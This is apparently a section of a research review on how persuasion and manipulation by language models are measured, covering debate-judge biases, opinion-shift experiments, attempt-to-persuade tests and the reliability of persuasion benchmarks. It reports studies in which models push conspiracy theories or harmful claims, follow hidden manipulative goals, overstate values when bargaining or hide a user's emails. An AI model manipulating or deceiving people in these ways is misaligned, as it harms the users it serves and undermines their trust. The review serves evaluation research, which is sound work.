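Speaking last still seemed to help in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. Khan and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write each round at the same time. They also showed the judge every transcript twice, with the debaters in opposite orders. Reedi and colleagues' debaters took turns, so each pair debated four times to cover every combination of side and speaking order.

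Model judges also tend to favour longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments earned higher ratings, so they settled on 100 words and rejected anything outside 70 to 150. Human judges show the same tendency. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, the preference for longer responses was 17.3 per cent among model judges and 12.9 per cent among human ones.

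Formatting may now affect a model's verdict more than the order of the answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on pairs of answers and measured a position bias of at most 0.04. Style bias, usually towards formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. A debater that uses headings and bullet points could plausibly gain the same advantage, though the study did not test debates. Converting both sides to plain text before judging would be an easy precaution.

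Asking the judge for its confidence is only a partial solution. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and sometimes reported more than 98 per cent confidence in a verdict that it reversed when the answers were swapped. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict raised its accuracy by 4 points, but repetition can't remove a consistent bias. Using several judges may not help. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of three to seven models were not significantly more accurate after a debate, however they combined their votes.

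Human judges have the same problem. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people read debates between models about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence to influence the reader. These tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactics had swayed at least one of six language models, so a typical attempt might have less effect.

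People also picked the real culprit more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63 per cent) than when it spoke second (41 per cent). People may favour the first speaker, whereas the models favour the last, or the mysteries in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier to solve. The study used only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

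## When no side, starting opinion or winner has been defined

A seaside town is considering a ban on holiday lets, and a resident asks a chatbot what to make of it. The chatbot replies that short lets can push up rents, that visitors keep cafés and shops in business, and that bans are hard to enforce. It then suggests a licence scheme. Nobody told the chatbot which side to take or asked the resident for an opinion before or after they read the answer.

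Most text that language models write has no assigned side, no reader whose starting opinion was recorded and no winner. A news summary or a long conversation about changing jobs can still affect what someone thinks, but it may not count as persuasion under O'Keefe's definition, which requires an intention to influence. The law may still apply to it. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, note that the EU's AI Act covers systems that manipulate people, whether or not they are intended to. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that the Act's prohibition applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

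### What can no longer be calculated

Suppose the resident's support for the ban falls from 60 to 50 out of 100. This is a success if the chatbot's task was to argue against the ban and a failure if its task was to argue for it, so without a side the change can't be scored as either. Measuring only the size of the change doesn't help much, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice, even when nothing has persuaded them. If one reader drifts from 60 to 57 and another from 60 to 63, the average change is zero, but the average *size* of the change is 3 points. The ban may also be the wrong thing to ask about, since the resident may now prefer a licence scheme.

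The score also has no baseline. A rating of 50 means little unless we know what the resident would have thought without reading anything, and we can't learn that by comparing the answer with another chatbot's.

Even when we know how much someone's opinion changed, it is hard to trace the change to a particular passage. The part about rents might raise the resident's support by 8 points and the part about enforcement might lower it by 8, for no net change. In a conversation of fifty messages, the cause could be a remark from the first day or a question the resident later answered alone.

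Comparisons between topics or models fail for a similar reason. Few people have settled views on holiday lets, but many readers of a news summary about abortion made up their minds long ago. Two chatbots also have different users, who ask different questions, and the same opening question can lead to different conversations.

A tester also cannot tell whether the resident ended up nearer the truth without knowing what the resident believed beforehand, even on a factual question such as whether rents fell in a similar town after a ban.

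Debates and before-and-after tests can supply each of these.

| Missing information | In a debate | In a before-and-after test |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Each speaker has an assigned side | The persuader has an assigned claim, or the question has two named ends |
| Zero point | The first vote, or an even split between debaters | A control group that reads or discusses something unrelated |
| Credit for a passage | Each speech belongs to one side, though a single vote still covers all of them | The tester asks again after each message, or repeats the test with a passage removed |
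| Comparison | The same motion, with debaters swapping sides | The same questions and scale, and similar readers |
| Nearness to the truth | A question with an answer key | The same factual question before and after |

All of this comes from decisions that testers make before anyone reads the text, so a better program can't recover it from the wording.

### Influence that nobody asked for

The missing information matters because ordinary answers may influence people. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports early evidence that they do. While Joe Biden was still expected to face Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential election, 695 registered voters each had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone. A control group of 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead.

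Voters who talked to a model divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after the conversation, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the control group, the increase was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. The better-known result, that Biden's lead in votes grew from 0.7 to 4.6 per cent, is larger mostly because each point that moves from Trump to Biden changes the lead by two. The rest of the difference comes from counting anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as a full vote for that candidate.

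Potter and colleagues couldn't identify which features of the conversations caused the shift. Their study also involved older models and a past election, but several studies from 2026 have similar findings.

In the largest study, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, with the model as a discussion partner, and the rest chatted about travel. The policy conversations shifted opinions significantly compared with the travel chats, though less than in earlier experiments that told models to persuade. The six models didn't differ significantly overall. The paper also reports that participants' answers to political questions moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10, but this figure ignores direction, so it includes people who merely answered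 a little differently the second time.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared spoken conversations with three versions of a model. One argued that a policy had gone too far, one argued that it had not gone far enough, and one had no assigned position. Compared with a control group, the first moved opinions up by 0.38 points, the second moved them down by 0.96, and the third moved them down by 0.37 (margin of error about 0.10 to 0.64). The best estimate is that the model with no assigned position shifted opinions about as much as the one arguing that the policy had gone too far, but in the opposite direction.

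A control group is essential here. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 9 of 29 people changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, compared with 16 of 27 whose chatbot always disagreed with them. The difference between the groups is informative, but the 9 changes alone don't show the balanced chatbot's effect, because all three groups in the study talked to a chatbot and some people would have changed their answers anyway.

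A conversation can change opinions even when nobody has asked the model to persuade. But these researchers found this by adding a fixed question and a rating of opinion before the conversation, and the better studies also added a control group. The methods below are attempts to measure persuasion with fewer of these additions.

### Working out the side afterwards

One solution is to have a judge read the text and decide which side it favours. Potter and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate the models' messages from −1 (for Biden) to 1 (for Trump). They had also tried GPT-4, but it often got the direction backwards. To check Claude's ratings, they had it rate the voters' own messages. Those ratings correlated at 0.943 with the support the voters had reported.

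That correlation is impressive, but the task was easier because many of the voters openly supported one candidate, while a chatbot's answer may favour one side only by what it leaves out. This fix assumes that the text takes a single side and that the judge's idea of neutral is right. A judge that treats housing as the main issue might read the licence scheme as a concession to landlords, and another might read it as a restriction on them.

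How strongly a model favoured Biden also didn't predict its effect on voters very well. Llama 3 was the most favourable to Biden of the three models, yet it moved Trump supporters the least, from 6.8 to 7.6 points for Biden. GPT-4 was the least favourable and moved them from 8.2 to 11.5. Some Trump supporters complained of bias and became firmer in their views. Among neutral voters the pattern was the opposite, and Llama 3 had the largest effect.

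Researchers can instead measure the model's position separately. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position. Measuring the position separately is safer than inferring it from the conversation, but it assumes that the position also shapes the answer being scored. The same paper found that models looked moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on particular topics cancelled out. A general political test would therefore be a poor guide to a model's position on a single topic such as holiday lets.

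The worst option is to infer a text's side from how its readers' opinions changed. Any average shift would then count as a success, even if the author had wanted to move readers the other way.

### Writing a neutral version

Another fix is to have a model write a neutral answer to the same question and compare the text with it. The neutral answer works as a zero point only if it has no persuasive effect of its own. The invented figures below show what happens when two neutral answers differ.

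| What readers saw | Average support for the ban | Apparent effect of the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 47 | |
| Nothing | 49 | −2 |
| Neutral version A, which lists three points for each side | 51 | −4 |
| Neutral version B, which gives only the rules of the ban | 45 | +2 |

The original answer seems to turn people against the ban if we use version A as the baseline, and in favour of it if we use version B. Both are reasonable ideas of neutrality, but listing equal numbers of points suggests that the two sides are equally strong, while giving only the rules may draw attention to the fines.

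Real control texts involve similar choices. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations against a set of information cards deliberately chosen to favour one option. Their comparison therefore measures how much more effect a conversation has than one-sided reading, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the conversation had no effect.

### Counting persuasion techniques

A program can also look for techniques that persuaders use, such as emotional appeals or citing evidence, which requires neither a side nor a reader. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) used this method on everyday conversations in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into opening questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations between one of five models and a model playing the user. In some conversations, the model answering the user had instructions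 to persuade, and in the rest it simply answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the replies for 40 techniques.

It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4 per cent of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that models persuade users in virtually all conversations, but caution that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

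The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69 per cent of replies. It appeared in 76 per cent of those on politics and 82 per cent of those on the forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the measure is probably detecting reasoning rather than persuasion. Longer replies also have more room for techniques, which could account for part of the gap between models and people. The measure also gives a positive result 99.96 per cent of the time, so it can't distinguish one answer from another.

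Grading each technique is more informative than recording whether it is there. *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (Ji, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) covers four types of argument: causal, empirical, emotional and moral. GPT-4o, playing five people with different backgrounds, rated how clearly each type appeared in an argument. Its average ratings correlated with those of human annotators at 0.60 to 0.72. However, the arguments came from simulated debates in which models were told to use or avoid a particular type, so the differences were probably clearer than in an ordinary answer.

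Ji and colleagues found that adding these labels improved predictions of persuasion on five datasets. But those datasets also contained outcome labels, which show how much weight to give each technique. Without outcome labels, anyone who adds up techniques has to assume each one has the same effect everywhere. Gong and colleagues' results make that doubtful, since emotional language seemed to help arguments on one topic and hurt them on another.

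Akbulut and colleagues tested the link between techniques and outcomes in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering someone's view of a financial choice, and told it to use manipulative techniques in one condition but not in the other. The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, which limits how well developers can estimate a model's influence before release by counting techniques.

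### Counting attempts

The last fix is to check whether the model tried to persuade at all. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known test of this, the Attempt to Persuade evaluation (APE). An attempt is any message that appears intended to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds.

APE has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories. For each claim, GPT-4o plays a person whose belief in it is between 0 and 20 out of 100. The tested model is told to persuade that person "as if your life depends on it". Another copy of GPT-4o is given the claim, the assigned direction and the conversation so far, and judges whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade. GPT-4o-mini checks separately for refusals.

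The judge gives only a yes or no because it can't grade attempts finely. When Kowal and colleagues had models argue at set levels of intensity, the judge identified the right level 86 per cent of the time with two levels, 58 per cent with three and 2 per cent with 100.

To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages, and the judge agreed with their majority 84 per cent of the time. The sample was small, at most 48 messages going by their description of how they drew it. It was also harder than usual, because it left out refusals and contained as many unusual cases as possible. The researchers agreed well with each other on harmful topics, but on harmless facts their agreement was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce. Even after discussing the definition, they couldn't agree on when a factual message is an attempt to persuade. This matters for the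 answer about holiday lets, because much of it is factual.

All the models tried to persuade when the claim was harmless. They differed most on clearly harmful claims, such as encouraging violence or human trafficking. GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of these 100 claims, although it refused every direct request to help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on about 30 per cent. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 56 to 74 per cent with other choices of judge and simulated person, but the general result was the same.

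These rates can change quickly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90 per cent when the model was set to reason briefly and 25 per cent when it was set to reason at length. Newer models have since replaced all three.

APE itself can't be used on the holiday-lets answer because it assigns a side. Chang and colleagues removed the instruction to persuade and tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The table shows how often the model's first reply counted as an attempt to persuade.

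| Type of claim | Example | Attempts without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | The earth orbits the sun | 91% |
| Controversial | Abortion should be illegal in all circumstances | 78% |
| Harmless opinion | Fresh juice tastes better than bottled juice | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | AI companies should ignore legal limits | 25% |
| Conspiracy theory | Airliners secretly spray toxic chemicals | 23% |
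| Clearly harmful | You should attack strangers | 0% |

The 91 per cent is reassuring, since the simulated person doubted a true statement and the model corrected them. The 78 per cent is stranger, because the controversial claims in APE form 50 opposing pairs, such as "life begins at conception" and "life begins at birth". If the model made an attempt on 78 of the 100 claims, it must have argued for both sides in at least 28 pairs. Most likely it raised points against whatever the person had just said, and the judge counted this as persuasion. A chatbot that mentions rents to an opponent of the ban and jobs to a supporter would get a high score for doing the same thing.

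The test also still depends on a defined side, because the judge counts only attempts to support the listed claim. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a reply arguing against the claim counts as no attempt. If the claim were "the town should ban holiday lets", a one-sided attack on the ban would score zero.

In the most worrying result, further training on the non-deceptive arguments in Anthropic's persuasion data raised the model's rate of persuasion attempts on conspiracy theories from 23 to 59 per cent. Training a model to be better at harmless advocacy may therefore also make it more likely to push false beliefs unasked, though so far the evidence comes from one small model.

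### Trying and succeeding

An attempt rate says nothing about how much a model changes people's minds. If *a* is the share of a model's messages that are attempts, then

average effect per message = *a* × (average effect of attempts) + (1 − *a*) × (average effect of other messages)

APE measures only *a*, the attempt rate. If messages without an attempt have no effect, a model that makes an attempt in 90 per cent of its messages and moves readers by 0.2 points each time has an average effect of 0.18 points. Under the same assumption, a model that makes an attempt in 10 per cent and moves readers by 5 points each time has an average effect of 0.5 points, almost three times as large. Messages without an attempt may also move readers, as the conversations with no assigned position suggest, so a model with an attempt rate of zero could still change opinions.

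Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro show how hard it is to connect attempts at manipulation with success. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google found that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier versions, but saw no evidence that it succeeded more. They reply that the average odds of a belief change had roughly doubled, and that the study was too small to show whether this increase was real. Their view that the model probably was more effective is a fair reading of the average, but it relies on Google's measurements of belief. The attempt rate couldn't have shown whether the model was more effective.

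The attempt rate is still useful for harmful topics, where tests on people would be unethical and a message that fails with one reader may work on another. A developer who wants the model to refuse to write terrorist recruitment messages only needs to know whether it refuses. However, a low rate in one setting may not carry over to others. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a comparison that ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The average correlation between settings was only 0.055.

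### The case for having no winner

The holiday-lets answer has no defined side, starting opinion or winner, and some of these may be better left undefined. The resident wanted help thinking about a local problem, and a test that makes the chatbot argue for or against the ban turns this into a contest. If the resident and the chatbot arrive at a licence scheme that neither had considered, this would be scored as a failure for both sides, even though the conversation went well.

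There is some evidence that asking for a winner changes the conversation. When Poungpeth and colleagues told their models to be persuasive, the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21 per cent to under 4 per cent. Training a chatbot to win may therefore make it less useful to the resident.

Naming a winner at the end of a conversation can also miss slow influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement, and the shifts were larger two weeks later than on the day. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations about UK policy, by contrast, most of the effect had gone when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. A verdict at the end of the conversation could therefore understate or overstate the lasting effect.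 Checking this requires a recorded starting opinion and a later survey.

Diffuse influence is harder to detect. If a chatbot's answers lower support for such bans by a tenth of a point among millions of readers, no ordinary experiment will detect the change. With a standard deviation of 25, the rule of thumb for sample sizes requires about a million people in each group. Leaving the outcome undefined doesn't make such a small effect easier to detect.

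Hewitt and colleagues provide the best example of measuring opinion change without defining a winner. They compared the opinion changes in their experiment with those from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. This comparison assumes that deliberative polls are a fair way for opinions to change, but nobody has to decide in advance which way they should change. Across the 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after talking to a model as they did in the polls. Opinion changes after chats about travel showed no such link, but that group was only a third as large, so a weak link would have been easier to miss.

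The match was only partial, because the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the deliberative polls but not after the conversations with models. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that similar results don't prove a similar process, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

No such poll exists for most questions people ask a chatbot, and the town would have to hold its own on holiday lets. A cheaper option is to ask residents before and after the conversation about the ban, a licence scheme, what they think has happened to rents, and how sure they are. A control group could talk to the chatbot about something else. The chatbot wouldn't need a side, and the results would show whether a resident came to prefer the licence scheme.

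## Checking a measure before relying on it

Suppose a developer runs one automated persuasion test on a new model and gets a low score. The score might be low only because of the particular questions used, another test might rank the same model near the top, and real people might respond quite differently from simulated ones. The developer should check for all three problems before citing the score as a reason to release the model.

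### Does the score repeat?

Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison of nine tests, published in October 2026, was the first to run existing automated persuasion tests on a common set of models. The fifteen models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B up to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Ten ran locally, and the other five, which the researchers call the frontier models, ran through online services (APIs). The researchers used only tests with working public code and left out tournaments, where a model's score depends on which other models take part.

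Every model got the same items, persuadee and judge. Sharing the persuadee removes a problem in three of the original tests, which had each model try to persuade a copy of itself. In those tests, a model that was hard to persuade would have looked like a poor persuader.

To see how much the scores depended on the particular items, the researchers split each test's items into two random halves, scored the models on each half and correlated the results. They did this 100 times. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so they adjusted the correlation *r* with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which raises 0.90 to 0.95. They also ran a fifth of the items twice and compared the two rankings.

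| Test | The persuader's task | Split-half reliability | Correlation between repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Rationale | Defend a given choice between two arguments | 0.97 | 0.89 |
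| MakeMePay | Con someone into donating | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a secret word | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Benign Request | Talk someone into something harmless | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a group | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Eight tests reached the usual standard of 0.80 for split-half reliability. Mislead Debate fell short, largely because the researchers had limited each message to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Without the limit, its reliability was 0.93. But the new ranking of the models correlated with the old one at only 0.21, so this one setting had changed most of the ranking.

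Reduce Meat passed, but its average hides a difference between characters. The persuaders that did best with the open-minded young woman tended to do worse with the conservative older man (the two rankings correlated at −0.30). Each character had only 40 conversations with each model, so some of this difference may be noise.

The researchers also replaced the judge or the persuadee with Claude Haiku 4.5. With the new judge, the Rationale and MakeMeSay rankings hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.97), but the Benign Request ranking changed more (0.73). With the new persuadee, the correlations were 0.77 for Subjective Opinion and 0.83 for Benign Request.

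A test's reliability also depends on how different the models are. If *B* is the variance between models, *W* is the variance of one model's results across items and *n* is the number of items, then

reliability = *B* / (*B* + *W*/*n*)

With *B* = 1, *W* = 20 and 180 items, the reliability is 0.90. If a developer runs the same test on a group of similar models, so that *B* falls to 0.25, the reliability drops to 0.69. A test that easily separates a tiny model from a frontier one may be much worse at separating two frontier models.

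### Consistent mistakes

A judge can also give the same wrong answer every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on about 541,000 judgements of chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. But when it judged every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a judge that ignored position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a smaller bias, choosing one position about 62 per cent of the time.

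Judging each pair in both orders balances out the bias caused by the order of the texts, but more verdicts depend on the order when the material is difficult. For the median judge, swapping the order changed 9 per cent of verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Two persuasive texts by strong models may also be difficult to tell apart.

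### Do different tests agree?

The nine persuasion tests use different units, from dollars to win rates, so Dementaviciute and colleagues compared how they ranked the models. They used Spearman's *ρ*, which for *n* models without ties is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's places in two rankings.

Across the eight reliable tests, the mean correlation was 0.25. In a ranking of fifteen, that corresponds to a typical difference of about 5.3 places, compared with 6.1 for random rankings. No pair of tests correlated above 0.73. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

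Noise can make two tests of the same ability appear to disagree. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. If the tests have reliabilities *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, then

estimated correlation without noise = observed correlation / √(*r*ₐ × *r*ᵦ)

Even for Reduce Meat and Benign Request, the two least reliable of the eight tests, the correction divides by 0.86, so a correlation of 0.25 would rise only to 0.29. The average corrected correlation was also 0.29, even though the researchers used low estimates of reliability, which make the correction larger. They compared this with 0.7, a common standard for two measures of the same thing. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.25, both tests would need a reliability of about 0.36.

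The correction accounts for random noise but not for shared biases, such as a judge scoring long answers higher, which would more likely make the tests agree too much. The small sample of fifteen models is a larger source of uncertainty. The interval for the average runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so a different set of models might have shown moderate agreement, but probably not agreement strong enough to treat the tests as interchangeable.

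Among the ten local models, the mean correlation was 0.35, mostly because the tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom. Among the five API models, which regulators worry about most, it was 0.00, but this evidence is weaker. Five models provide only ten pairs to rank, and the published reliabilities come from all fifteen models. If the five have similar scores, noise could account for more of the disagreement between tests.

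### Models that decline to persuade

Part of the disagreement arises because some models refuse some of the tasks. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, so on a test that counts successes, a model's score is the share of tasks it attempted multiplied by its success rate on those attempts.

| | Tasks attempted | Success when attempting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 80% | 0.40 |
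| Model B | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Model A is more persuasive but gets the lower score. The 0.40 is the right number for judging what an ordinary user will get from the released model, but someone worried about users who get around the refusals needs the 80 per cent.

Most published tests don't report both. Of the seven academic studies from which the tests came, five don't mention refusals at all.

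When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refused and empty attempts, the mean correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the increase came from a few extreme cases. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and excluding those games accounted for more than half of the increase. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both refused nearly every round of MakeMePay.

Counting only outright refusals misses models that accept the task and then do something else. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64 per cent of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs that either refused or corrected the claim ranged from 12 per cent for EXAONE 4.0.1 32B to 84 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. Models with a higher share tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.81.

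The ranking changes completely if we count only the paragraphs that support the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's persuaded the listener 91 per cent of the time, against a median of 63 per cent. But only 36 per cent of its paragraphs supported the claim, so if its corrections never led to the false answer, its overall score would be about 33 per cent (0.36 × 0.91). A model that declined to support the claim as rarely as EXAONE and had the median success rate would score about 55 per cent.

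Scoring False Claim this way also raises its average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38. Much of the apparent disagreement about persuasive ability was therefore disagreement about which tasks to do.

The 91 per cent may still be too high. GPT-5.6 Sol may have supported mostly the claims that were easiest to defend, which would raise its success rate. GPT-4.1-mini both labelled the paragraphs and played the listener, so it may have been less likely to count a paragraph as support if it found it unconvincing. A fairer comparison would use a different model for the labelling and include only the questions and strategies for which every model wrote a supporting paragraph.

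### General capability

The tests also differ in how strongly they correlate with general capability. The researchers measured each model's general capability by averaging its standardised results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The table gives the correlation between this average and each reliable test.

| Test | Correlation with general capability |
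|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | −0.04 |
| False Claim | −0.57 |

Scores on Subjective Opinion correlate more strongly with general capability than with scores on any other persuasion test, so a developer who already knows how a model did on ordinary benchmarks may learn little from its Subjective Opinion ranking. On False Claim, more capable models tended to score lower because they declined the task more often.

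Shared dependence on capability can make two tests agree. The partial correlation estimates what remains when capability, *C*, is taken out:

*ρ*ₐᵦ without *C* = (*ρ*ₐᵦ − *ρ*ₐ꜀*ρ*ᵦ꜀) / √((1 − *ρ*ₐ꜀²)(1 − *ρ*ᵦ꜀²))

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate at 0.56, but their partial correlation is −0.01 after controlling for capability. This is because the product of their correlations with capability, 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57, is almost the same as their correlation with each other. For False Claim and Reduce Meat, controlling for capability raises the correlation from −0.11 to 0.39. Across all pairs, the mean correlation falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

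A persuader needs to know facts and stay on topic, and a more capable model may be more persuasive for those reasons. Removing the effect of capability from a persuasion score therefore wouldn't necessarily make the score correct. Reporting the correlation between the score and general capability still helps readers judge how far the score could simply be measuring general capability.

### Open persuasion and manipulation

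Scores on the five tests that allow open, rational persuasion correlated moderately with each other (mean 0.56). Scores on the three reliable tests that require manipulation (False Claim, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay) had almost no correlation with each other (mean 0.03) or with the other five (mean 0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulative ones.

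This pattern is plausible but may be due to chance, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests. The *p*-value for this grouping was 0.036 before correcting for the number of groupings tried and 0.39 afterwards. Removing either refusals or capability also shrank the gap between the groups by about two thirds.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) found similarly weak agreement when they looked only at manipulation. They placed six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in 13,590 scenarios across six settings. In each setting they varied what the instructions said about manipulation, the model's incentives and how useful manipulation would be.

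| Setting | What the score measures | What affected it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | How often the model overstates what a resource is worth to it | A penalty for lying |
| Village Commons | How much the model holds back from a common pool | The instructions |
| Debate | How far jurors move towards a false claim | The jurors' starting beliefs |
| Sales | How often the model misleads a buyer | The quality of the product |
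| Committee | How far the model overrates a favoured candidate | The strength of the candidates |
| Inbox Triage | How often the model hides emails on a certain topic | The instructions |

The researchers ranked the models by their scores when the instructions permitted manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a mean correlation of 0.055, which is the average across the ten pairs of rankings from the first five settings. The Debate and Village Commons rankings correlated at −0.60. With six models, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so we can learn very little from any one pair.

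Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. That may be right, but the settings don't all measure the same thing. Debate measures success with jurors, while Sales measures how often the model misleads, whether or not the buyer believes it. In Village Commons, a model that contributes nothing gets the highest possible score even if it deceives nobody. These differences must explain some of the disagreement between settings.

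The results on what encourages manipulation are more useful for designing a test. In Bargaining, a real penalty changed the models' behaviour a lot. In four other settings, where the incentive was only stated in the prompt, it had much less effect. The researchers held out Inbox Triage to check their predictions and found, as they expected, that the instructions mattered about six times as much as the difficulty.

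Models also reacted differently to the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost no emails even when allowed to. Llama 3.3 70B hid important emails on the unwanted topic about 20 percentage points more often than others, even when its instructions forbade this. A developer who tests a model with only one set of instructions could therefore miss quite different behavior under another.

### Does the score agree with people?

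Among the nine tests, only Rationale came with human verdicts that Dementaviciute and colleagues could use to check the judge, and chance would have produced some of the judge's 77 per cent agreement with them. Cohen's *κ* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The judge's *κ* was 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 39 per cent agreement. This was an improvement on the judge in the original study, which had a *κ* of 0.46. Both *κ* values concern perceived persuasiveness.

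Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement usually makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, their 21 judges matched between 79 and 85 per cent of human verdicts, but had *κ* values of only 0.38 to 0.51.

They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. With three equally common answers, chance agreement is one third, and a judge that agreed 85 per cent of the time would have a *κ* of about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while *κ* appears to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner where people saw none. This matters when judging persuasion because two competent texts often have nearly the same effect.

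A judge's ranking also depends on the material used to test it. GPT-4o, the judge in the nine-test comparison, ranked 8th of 21 on MT-Bench, which tests whether a judge can predict which answer people prefer, and 18th on JudgeBench, which tests whether it can recognise the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th to 20th. The MT-Bench scores were close together, so small differences moved judges several places, but a judge can still be good at the first task and poor at the second. Neither benchmark is about persuasion, so a developer would need to test the judge again on persuasive texts.

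The same study reports that judges hardly favour longer answers, with a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for every model. This is surprisingly low, because in a sample of about 2,400 pairs, chance alone would usually produce correlations of around 0.02. The result may reflect how the correlation was calculated more than how the judges behave, so developers should keep controlling for length.

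Simulated persuadees need a separate check, since the study by Doudkin and colleagues found effects on them several times larger than the effects on people. Checking all fifteen models with human participants would be expensive, but a developer could start with five that the automated test places far apart. Two random rankings of five models would match exactly only once in 120 times, so a match between the automated and human rankings would be reasonably good evidence for the test, though only for that task and that kind of audience.

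### Laboratory effects and the outside world

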